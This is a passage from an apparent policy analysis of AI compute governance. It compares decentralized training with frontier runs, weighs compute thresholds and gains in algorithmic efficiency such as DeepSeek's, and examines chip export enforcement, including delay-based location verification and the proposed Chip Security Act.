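The real gap is probably wider, because the data-center figure assumes that chips average 30% of their peak speed, while Templar's figure is close to the full peak speed of the hardware in the Covenant run. In that run, about 24 participants at a time submitted updates from eight B200s each. If those chips also averaged 30%, the data center would be about 1,000 times as fast. Import AI compares the chips themselves, with about 160 behind Covenant-72B and tens to hundreds of thousands behind a frontier model.

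To see how far such networks might grow, Epoch AI looks at Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move. At its peak it reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, that comes to

2.43 × 10^18 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is twice the EU's threshold and similar to the compute developers used to train GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. But Kryś and colleagues warn against converting Folding@home's speed directly into training compute, because its work is so different from AI training.

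Pluralis' run on consumer-grade GPUs suggests a lower figure. Its 1,700 GPUs performed 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP in about three weeks. At the same rate per GPU, the 280,000 GPUs that Folding@home had at its peak would perform 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, less than half the compute used to train DeepSeek v3. This estimate is somewhat low, since Pluralis' GPUs weren't all online at once and later software should use GPUs more efficiently. Still, a network that size could probably supply an amount of compute closer to DeepSeek v3's than to that of today's largest runs.

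Bitcoin shows how much hardware a network can attract when it pays its participants. Epoch AI values the equipment behind it at about $30 billion, enough to pay for a one-gigawatt AI data center that could train a model using 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The comparison is only about money, because Bitcoin machines' specialized chips can't train AI models. A network of that size is also visible to outsiders. Epoch AI based its valuation on costs that IREN, a listed mining company, had reported to its investors.

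| Run, limit or hypothetical network | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Folding@home's GPUs for 100 days, at Pluralis' rate | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| EU threshold | 10^25 |
| Folding@home's peak speed for 100 days | 2 × 10^25 |
| California threshold | 10^26 |
| Grok 4, the largest known training run | 5 × 10^26 |
| AI data center worth as much as Bitcoin's hardware | 3 × 10^27 |

Existing data centers also have idle chips. Epoch AI counted 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide in late 2025, and the largest site held less than 2% of them. A small share of the rest would make a powerful network, but the owners would have to choose to lend their chips to a volunteer project rather than rent them out.

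### Why Epoch AI expects no catch-up this decade

Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralized training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the compute used in frontier training had grown about fivefold a year. If both rates continued, decentralized runs would catch up in five and a half years, around the middle of 2031.

They would probably run out of hardware first. Epoch AI concludes from the comparisons with Folding@home and Bitcoin that today's networks could become 30 to 3,000 times as large and, with longer runs, use 50 to 5,000 times as much compute. It says this could sustain the current growth for three to six years. That looks too long, because at 20-fold growth a year even a 5,000-fold increase takes less than three years.

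Growth also seems to have slowed. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which came out about 16 months earlier. That is slightly under fivefold a year, about the frontier's long-run rate. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but if this pace is typical, the gap between volunteer runs and the frontier is neither widening nor closing.

The leading companies can also adopt any method that volunteers invent, as Kryś and colleagues point out, and they have far more chips to use it on. Even with equal compute, a decentralized network would produce a somewhat worse model because its machines communicate less. Epoch AI still expects better hardware and algorithms to help decentralized projects produce useful open models that don't trail too far behind.

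### Will home computers ever matter at the frontier?

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) go further than Epoch AI. They propose AI chips with a built-in processor that can prove what the chip has been doing, and they consider which chips would need one. They think training the most powerful models of the day on large numbers of home computers is "unlikely to ever be feasible", so governments could probably exempt gaming cards.

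One of their reasons is that there aren't enough powerful gaming cards in the world to rival the largest clusters, and anyone who tried to collect them would attract attention. They accept that malicious users could run or fine-tune models on a few cards, but expect this to do little harm as long as companies keep the parameters of powerful models secure. That condition is a weak point because developers keep publishing powerful open-weight models.

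People who agree that home computers won't reach the frontier disagree about why. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that the internet was too slow and unreliable. In a later analysis, Epoch AI was optimistic about bandwidth and concluded that the real limit is the supply of chips. The difference matters for policy because a new algorithm could quickly remove a bandwidth limit, but a shortage of chips would remain until people acquired more hardware.

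Reinforcement learning makes the forecast less certain because it suits scattered machines well. The gap could narrow if developers come to rely on it for most of a model's ability. Erdil said of this possibility, "It is something we don't understand as well".

### Are compute thresholds already failing?

Dean Ball, who writes the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, thinks thresholds are a poor long-term basis for regulation even without decentralized training. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more small developers, so regulators have to raise it. But developers also learn to do more with less compute, so a higher threshold misses capable models. As an example, Ball notes in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that models with 8 billion parameters matched GPT-4 on key benchmarks within 18 months. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds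 are Ineffective* adds that developers would cut their compute even without a legal reason to, because it costs money.

Ball thinks training across several sites makes this worse. If a rule requires data centers to identify only their largest customers, everyone knows that smaller customers won't be checked. Ball fears that regulation would drive AI development out of sight, and compares this to the war on drugs. But Ball is mostly describing training in data centers. Ball criticizes thresholds but considers a Folding@home for AI unlikely, a view close to Epoch AI's on what volunteers can do.

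Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, argues in *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024) that AI is an outgrowth of ordinary computing, and that proposals to govern it tend to be unworkable or to require an extraordinary concentration of power. A later version of the argument, *It's just distributed computing*, says that real control would have to cover data, computing power, networks and software, and so amount to "total control of distributed computing". Mueller would regulate particular uses of AI instead.

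Scattered hardware doesn't necessarily make current thresholds unenforceable, because the EU can require a few large companies to report their biggest training runs without controlling anybody's home computer. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends thresholds as the best measure available for picking out general-purpose models that deserve closer scrutiny. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that frontier language models have consistently been trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in them first.

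Ball accepts thresholds as a temporary way to get the leading companies to talk to the government, so the disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. Much of it depends on what happens when a developer crosses a threshold. A well-known company has little to gain by hiding a training run to avoid writing a safety report, but if crossing the threshold were illegal, a developer who wanted to go ahead would have a much better reason to hide the run.

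### What a ban on large runs would change

Barnett's paper considers an agreement under which states would prohibit training above a certain amount of compute, move large clusters into monitored data centers and restrict research that makes the limit less effective, including research on distributed training.

A ban would weaken some of Epoch AI's reassurance, which depends on the largest training runs continuing to grow. If governments capped runs at 10^26 FLOP, decentralized projects would have a fixed target of about 200 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B. Starting from March 2026, they would reach it in a little over three years if their runs grew fivefold a year, or in less than two if they grew 20-fold. At those rates, they would reach the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold between early 2027 and early 2028. These estimates assume that the projects can find enough hardware, which a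 ban might make harder if it covered the data-center chips they mostly use.

How much that matters depends on whether a model is dangerous because of what it can do or because it is ahead of everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie think it will probably be enough to govern the "ever-moving frontier", because the organizations with the most compute can use their better models to defend against weaker ones. On that view, regulators can keep raising the threshold. Barnett worries about models that could cause a catastrophe, or help to build another model that could, even if they are years behind the leaders. To cover those models, regulators would have to lower the threshold as training became more efficient.

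In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) warns that a developer determined to avoid regulation might manage frontier-scale training on scattered hardware, and recommends countermeasures including chip tracking and whistleblowing. Barnett mentions others, including a memory limit for unmonitored clusters, a lower limit on their size, and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic.

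The smaller the clusters a government wants to monitor, the more people it has to watch who have nothing to do with frontier AI. A limit on only gigawatt sites affects a dozen companies, while a limit on single servers would affect university departments and small businesses, and searching internet traffic could affect everyone. Mueller's warning about total control seems exaggerated for the laws of 2026, but it would fairly describe a ban that had to reach that far.

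## Can better software make up for missing chips?

Better software lets a developer with few chips match what the leaders could do a year or two earlier. It rarely lets that developer overtake the leaders, because they also use better software and have far more chips. People who download a finished model can come closer to the leaders, since someone else has already supplied the chips for training.

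### The same ability for less computation

Algorithmic efficiency is how much ability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. It rises when researchers find better model designs, better training text or methods that waste fewer operations. They usually measure it by how much less compute a new model needs to match an old one. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that matching AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition system from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. Hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law would have gained a factor of 11 in that time.

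For language models, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate a gain of about sixfold a year. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models, and assumed that

capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b.

Here k is the ability that extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained the different sizes within each generation by the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed level of capability fell each year by a factor of

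e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

The table applies that rate to a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. The figures are based on H100s running at 30% of their peak speed, a training time of a little over three months and a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Years from now | FLOP for the same capability | H100s needed | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 20,000 | $94 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3,300 | $16 million |
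| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 560 | $2.6 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 93 | $430,000 |

After two years, the training run would be slightly smaller than DeepSeek v3's. After three years, it would be about as large as Covenant-72B's, which is the largest training run completed over the internet.

The rate is very uncertain. The estimate is a fourfold gain a year based on the Llama 2 models alone and 20-fold based on the Llama 3.1 models. The full range runs from no gain to 50-fold. Over three years, a 20-fold annual gain compounds to 125 times as much as a fourfold one.

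Ho and colleagues also assume that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large training runs, which is probably wrong. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little in small runs but much more in large ones. In Davidson's invented example, a new design saves 10% of the compute at 10^20 FLOP but makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. If real improvements follow this pattern, a small laboratory gains less from them than the table suggests.

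Recent figures from the leading companies suggest that algorithms matter a great deal. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to algorithms. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning after the initial training. A commenter replied that the largest Claude models may have used more, since Kaplan's claim covers only most of them. Even so, xAI's Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, and Anthropic has since released better models trained with a fraction of that compute.

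Algorithmic progress may also have sped up. OpenAI published a measure of how well 13 of its models, before any reinforcement learning, predict code they haven't seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This doesn't by itself show that algorithms are improving faster, because a model also predicts better if it trains with more compute or on text that resembles the test.

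### How DeepSeek worked around slower links

DeepSeek v3 is the best-known case of software making up for restricted hardware. DeepSeek trained the model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, the China version of the H100, whose links between chips in the same server carry less than half as much data.

DeepSeek saved most of its compute through the model's design. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most parameters belong to small subnetworks called experts. In each layer, a router picks eight of 256 experts for every token, so the model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters to process each one.

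This saves arithmetic but makes communication harder. The experts are spread over many servers, and each token's data must travel to its chosen experts and back. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says the chips would otherwise have spent about as much time moving this data as calculating. The engineers therefore limited each token to experts in at most four servers, which cut traffic on the slow network between servers. They also set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to move data, and arranged the work so that a chip could exchange data for one batch while calculating another. They did most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which saved time and memory.

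DeepSeek-V3's whole training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, or about 57 days. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares this with 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or slightly worse. Llama took 11 times as many chip-hours because it uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses. Both models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so each H800 did about as much useful arithmetic per hour as each of Meta's H100s.

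That is still an achievement with slower links, though DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers, which these chips are rated to process twice as fast. V3 also fits what researchers already knew about how much computing training takes. The formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predict about 2.5 million chip-hours for a model of its size, close to what DeepSeek reported.

### What the $5.6 million leaves out

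DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million by multiplying its chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure covers only the final run, though many people took it as the price of building a leading model. It leaves out salaries, data preparation, and the earlier research and test runs that settled the design. It also leaves out the cost of training another DeepSeek model, from whose answers V3 learned some of its reasoning.

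The $5.6 million figure also doesn't measure how much money a company needs to start. At the 2025 price of an H100, buying 2,048 chips would cost $45 million to $61 million. A competitor who copies the published design can skip much of the research, so $5.6 million is closer to the cost of repeating V3 than to the cost of inventing it.

According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" and that money had not held the company back.

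### DeepSeek in 2026

The company has kept making its models more efficient. Its V4.1-Flash model has 552 billion parameters but uses only about 8 billion to read a token and 16 billion to write one, according to 虎嗅's *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site. Its working memory of a conversation takes up about 890 bytes per token, around 370 times less than Llama 3.3's, so a million tokens would take up less than a gigabyte. An update in October cut the cost of a typical task for an AI agent from 3.3 yuan to 1.3.

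Still, DeepSeek wants more hardware. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, write that it "has models but cannot buy the compute it needs". Traces in V4-Flash suggest that DeepSeek has had some access to banned Blackwell chips. According to two people cited in The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, Liang told investors that training on more domestic chips is a major priority. Huawei would start delivering them as early as the fourth quarter of 2026.

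DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026) calls this a crucial test for a Chinese alternative to Nvidia.

In June 2026, a Huawei-led team said it had carried out the later stages of training on a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters, using about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs (James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Together, those chips match about 770 H100s in arithmetic speed. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, says Chinese chips do well at running models but struggle with training them. The initial training of a frontier model needs far more chips, and 虎嗅 expects communication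 between chips and breakdowns to cause trouble in clusters of 10,000 or more. DeepSeek calls the plan its biggest gamble, and the full results may not be clear until 2028.

Publishing its software helps DeepSeek switch from Nvidia to Huawei. In September 2026, it released versions of its main programming tools for Huawei's chips, making it easier for other developers to leave Nvidia too. Shan and Patel think DeepSeek could rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. If so, software will have helped the company change suppliers, but it will still need chips.

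### What people do with open weights

Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the result of millions of chip-hours without owning the chips. For hobbyists, universities and small companies, downloading a model does more to get around the hardware shortage than any training method of their own. They adapt the model to their machines and needs in three main ways.

Users often compress a model by shortening its 16-bit parameters to 4 bits, which can represent only 16 different values. The software divides the parameters into small blocks and gives each block its own scale. It then divides each parameter by the scale and rounds the result to a whole number. If the largest number in a block is 0.42, the software can set the scale at 0.06, so 0.42 becomes 7 and 0.25 becomes 4. The computer later reads that 4 as 4 × 0.06 = 0.24. A block with one unusually large number, such as 4.2, needs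 a scale of 0.6, and 0.25 then rounds to zero. Small blocks limit this damage. At 4 bits, quality typically falls by a few percent, but the loss grows quickly with fewer bits.

**Fine-tuning.** The usual shortcut is to freeze the model and train a small number of added parameters. One large table of parameters in a 70-billion-parameter model might have 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or 67 million numbers. The user adds two narrow tables, 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192, whose product adjusts the large one. Together, the narrow tables have 262,144 numbers, 0.4% as many as the large table. That is enough to teach the model a style or a format, but a new language usually requires retraining all the parameters on a lot of text.

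Retraining an existing model still takes much less computing than training a new one. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists about 6 million chip-hours for Apertus-70B, which its Swiss developers trained from scratch. The developers of SEA-LION used about 76,000, or 1.3% as many, to adapt Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama to Southeast Asian languages. Adapting Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma took them 1,350 chip-hours, or about a week on a single server with eight H100s. At $5 per chip-hour, that would cost about $6,750.

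**Distillation** trains a small model, the student, to produce answers similar to those of a larger one, the teacher. A good teacher also writes out its reasoning, which gives the student far more to learn from. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the ordinary version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B scored 47%, according to Epoch AI. A version that DeepSeek trained on answers from its much larger R1 model scored 62%. By May 2025, a distilled model a quarter the size of Qwen2.5-32B scored 61%, about twice GPT-4's score two years earlier.

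These methods let the user get by with fewer chips, but someone had to train the original model. Distillation can't produce the first model with a new ability, and Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate because a distilled model's training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the original. Companies with closed models generally forbid competitors to train on their models' answers and can block accounts that collect too many.

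The supply of open models also depends on governments and on developers' willingness to publish. 虎嗅 reports that China now controls technology exports involving models with more than 2 trillion parameters. The controls affect Moonshot AI's plan to sell its 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 through Amazon's cloud, but 虎嗅 expects them to have less direct effect on models published under open licenses.

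### What runs on one gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090 could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, from July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, close to the 75% scored by OpenAI's o1, one of the leading models of December 2024. Epoch AI warned that the real lag may be longer because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to popular tests.

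The result is similar for a more recent model. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, has 35 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up at least 17.5 gigabytes, so they fit on the 32-gigabyte card. The model scores 144.9 on Epoch AI's combined index, between OpenAI's o3-mini of January 2025 (141.6) and o3 of April 2025 (147.3), which puts it 10 to 13 months behind. The score is for Alibaba's hosted version, and a 4-bit copy at home would do slightly worse.

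The best open models of any size have trailed the closed frontier by only about four months, on average, since January 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that lifted Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion. But even at 4 bits, Kimi K3 needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, as much as 44 RTX 5090s or 18 H100s have. The four-month figure therefore doesn't show what anyone can do at home, because a machine that can run Kimi K3 costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

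Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, points out that a single number for the gap can also hide which abilities lag most. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, forecasts that in roughly 18 months one RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM 5.2, one of the largest open models. That is compatible with past progress, though the frontier will also have advanced by then. A card that cost under $2,500 when Epoch AI first tested the idea now costs about $8,500.

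### Do chips matter less, then?

Even if the same ability costs six times less each year, chips don't necessarily matter less. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why by describing two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that everyone, including those with the most compute, can get more from the compute they already have.

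Suppose a new capability takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP today, and three developers can use 10^26, 10^25 and 10^23 FLOP. If better software makes compute six times as effective every year, the largest developer reaches the capability within a year, the middle one within two, and the smallest in a little over four. By then, the largest can do what would have taken about 2 × 10^29 FLOP at the start, and it still has ten times as much compute as the middle developer and 1,000 times as much as the smallest.

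If everyone has the same algorithms, the time it takes to catch up with a rival's present ability is

lag in years = log(rival's compute ÷ own compute) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain).

If software efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about 15 months behind. If it improves 20-fold a year, the lag would be only nine months, but the leader would also make more progress in each of those months, so its lead wouldn't necessarily be smaller.

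Real developers don't all have the same algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, an eleventh of Epoch's speculative figure for GPT-5. Under the formula, Moonshot would need about 16 months to match GPT-5, but Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 in less than six months. Skilled engineers, published research and possibly distillation seem to have made up for much of the missing compute.

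Covenant-72B, by contrast, matched the 2023 model Llama 2 on general knowledge with a little over half as much compute. At the sixfold annual rate, 32 months of progress should have cut the requirement more than 100-fold. Training over slow connections may explain part of the shortfall, but the shortfall is much too large for that to be the only cause. The volunteers who trained the model apparently lacked the data and training recipes that produced most of the gain elsewhere. Pilz and colleagues expected this kind of inequality, because leading companies increasingly keep their methods secret.

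A developer can also catch up when extra performance stops being useful. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s. A small model that summarizes letters well enough may be as useful for that task as the best model. But in trading or cyber conflict, where success depends on beating an opponent, even a small lead can remain valuable.

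A leading company also needs more chips than the size of its final training run suggests. At 30% of peak speed, the Anthropic-Amazon data center in New Carlisle could perform 10^26 FLOP in under three days. Anthropic also needs chips to serve customers and test ideas, including the algorithms that make its training runs so small. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

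Efficiency gains therefore do less to weaken chip restrictions meant to keep a rival behind than those meant to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach. The first kind depends on relative compute, which greater efficiency doesn't change, though the rival may narrow the gap with better engineering. For the second, the government has to consider the absolute amount of compute the ability requires, which falls by more than 99% in three years if efficiency improves sixfold each year.

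## Can chip tracking and enforcement close the gaps?

Chip tracking could expose a large diversion much sooner than inspections do, but it can't bring the chips back or reveal who is renting them. In December 2026, Congress was close to passing a law that would make exporters track their AI chips. The Commerce Department would choose the method, and some of the options are weak.

### A small agency with a long list of goods

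BIS, which controls exports of goods ranging from machine tools to AI chips, had fewer than 600 employees in 2025. Congress gave it about $191 million for fiscal 2025 and $235 million for fiscal 2026. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case say that servers worth more than twice that 2026 budget went to China in about three weeks.

In an end-use check, BIS officers visit a buyer to confirm that it exists and still has what it bought. They completed about 1,500 checks in fiscal 2023, a record, but these covered every kind of controlled product in every country. In 2025, one officer was responsible for Southeast Asia and Australia. In China, BIS needs the government's cooperation to inspect anything. If the government stalls, BIS can restrict later sales to the buyer but still won't know where the first delivery went.

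FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a hawkish Washington think tank, argues that BIS can't keep up with smuggling on the scale of $1 billion in three months. More inspectors would help, but they would also have to tell real servers from fakes. At one customer, Super Micro's own auditors counted 2,107 servers that prosecutors say were replicas.

### Vetting the buyer

Licensing lets BIS stop a sale before the chips are exported. BIS reviews applications with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, and the result depends on how well these agencies check the buyer.

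One approval for H200 chips became controversial because the buyer's office appeared to be vacant. An empty office doesn't prove diversion, since a company can keep its staff and servers elsewhere. But H200 licenses rely on buyers to screen their customers and keep out military users, and BIS can hardly trust a company to do that without knowing where it operates. Mistakes in approving buyers could involve many chips. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that documents show the administration approved huge sales to Chinese companies. *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that lawmakers have also called for oversight of how the Commerce Department handles export policy.

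Until November 2026, most sales to Malaysia or Singapore needed no license, so the only check was the seller's duty not to supply chips that it knew would probably end up in China. In May 2025, BIS published a list of warning signs, including a buyer founded after the first controls in October 2022, a buyer with no online presence, and a data center that can't show it has enough power for the chips it is ordering.

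A seller has little commercial reason to search for these signs, because it loses the order if it finds one. Caro argues that Nvidia built its business on selling to everyone without needing to know where the chips ended up. Nvidia also sells many of its chips through server makers and distributors, so the company that deals with the final buyer may be two steps removed from Nvidia. The duty to know the customer works best when BIS can later prove what the seller knew, which usually takes emails or a witness.

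### Paying insiders to come forward

Diverting chips on a large scale takes many people to sign for the pallets, repack the servers and, in the Super Micro case, allegedly set up the replicas. In May 2026, the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which is meant to encourage such people to report violations. As introduced in 2025, the bill would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines that BIS collects with their help and protect them from retaliation by their employers. The US securities regulator has run a similar program for more than a decade.

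Informants could receive very large rewards, because the civil fine for an illegal export can reach twice the value of the transaction. For $510 million worth of servers, the fine could be about $1 billion and the informant's reward $100 million to $300 million. But rewards are paid from what BIS collects, and a shell company may have no assets to collect. The incentive is therefore strongest for employees of large, established companies. This suits the problem fairly well, since two big cases account for most of the documented diversion.

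### How a chip can prove that it is nearby

With location verification, BIS or an exporter could check a chip without visiting it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a popular method, which measures how long a message takes to reach the chip and come back:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
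3. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and records how long the reply took.

Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. And because no signal travels faster than light, the delay puts a limit on the distance. Light covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds in each direction, so the chip must be within

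5 × 300 = 1,500 kilometers.

Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, which lowers the limit on the chip's distance to about 1,000 kilometers. The chip is usually closer than that, because cables rarely run straight and signing takes time.

| Round trip | Limit at the speed of light | Limit in fiber |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 100 km |
| 5 milliseconds | 750 km | 500 km |
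| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 20 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 2,000 km |

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so even at the speed of light a signal would take more than 17 milliseconds to travel there and back. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it can't be in mainland China. Hanoi is harder because it is less than 150 kilometers from the Chinese border. To rule out China, a server there would need the reply in under a millisecond, which leaves the chip hardly any time to sign it.

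A fast reply shows that the chip is near, but a slow one is inconclusive because the network may be congested or the cable may take a long detour. An owner can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but can't make it seem closer without obtaining its secret key, so the method depends on how well the chip protects that key.

A chip that doesn't respond to a location check may be in China, but it may also be broken, switched off or still in its box. If a million chips were checked and 1% failed to respond for innocent reasons, someone would have to investigate those 10,000 cases in each round of checks. Exporters could handle most of them, but BIS would still have to decide which explanations to believe.

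Satellite navigation wouldn't work as well as the delay method. GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data center, and they are easy to fake. The delay method also reveals less, since it gives only a maximum distance and doesn't read the data on the chip.

Location checks would have been useful against the alleged replicas, because a non-working server can't produce a signature. But they don't prevent rentals, because a B200 that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia is where its owner says it is.

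### Demonstrations and Nvidia's own software

Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s, using ordinary Google cloud servers to send the messages. James Petrie, a compute security expert, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows its processors already contain the necessary key. If he is right, the remaining work would be mostly software.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank whose researchers favor location verification, estimates that the software update might cost less than $1 million. It also expects a full system to need 100 to 500 dedicated servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The upper figure is about the value of the shipment that Malaysia intercepted in October 2026. These estimates come from supporters and probably leave out much of the cost of following up failed checks. The demonstration also used a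 cooperative owner, so it doesn't show how well the system would work against someone trying to cheat.

Nvidia announced software called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. It lets customers monitor their chips across several data centers and could show which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia wouldn't elaborate on whether the software could prevent smuggling. The software is optional, and a smuggler would choose not to use it, but it could help an honest cloud company show a supplier that no chips are missing.

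The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, publicly called compulsory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who worked with Nvidia on the technical questions, says the company's representatives told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Foster supports compulsory tracking, so he has an interest in reporting this, but the H100 demonstration makes his account believable.

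### Where the Chip Security Act stands

The Chip Security Act would make tracking compulsory for exported AI chips. On December 9, 2026, it was close to becoming law. A senior House Republican had released the final text of the annual defense bill the day before, and The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) confirms that the bill includes the act. Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) reports that the House could vote that week. The Senate and the president would then have to approve the bill.

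The defense bill containing the chip measures looks likely to pass. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leaders of both chambers had agreed to include the measures, and that Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. The bill would also ban Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months and require the Commerce Department to control remote access to AI chips.

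Reports from the summer of 2026 are confusing because the House and Senate were working on separate defense bills. On July 15, *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) relayed news that the Senate's bill would include the Chip Security Act, a day after Democrats had voted against starting debate on it. The House passed its own bill a week later by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*), but neither event made chip tracking law.

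Support for the act itself has been much broader. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from the office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, the act's House sponsor. The details below come from the version the committee approved, which may differ from the December text.

### What the act would require

Within a year of becoming law, the Chip Security Act would oblige the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips, so that there is a reliable way to check whether they have been diverted. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the definition covers more than location signals. Periodic inspections would also count, as would legal attestations, in which a company formally states where its chips are.

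The choice of verification method matters more than anything else in the act. Attestations are easy to provide, but in the case of the 750 servers, the defendants allegedly signed false statements about the destination. Inspections are better, though Rehman objects that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced, and that a company with advance notice can move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive. Signed location checks would be the hardest to fake, especially if combined with surprise visits.

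Exporters would also have to tell BIS when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip is still where it should be, or when there are signs of tampering. This would stop a seller from ignoring the problem when a customer's chips stop responding.

The schedule has slipped. The original bill of May 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days to introduce the basic mechanisms. In July 2025, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) extended this to one year. The department would have two years to study stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. If the act became law in December 2026, basic tracking could arrive as late as December 2027 and the stronger kind as late as the end of 2030. The rule would cover only new exports, so it wouldn't find the chips that smugglers have already brought into China.

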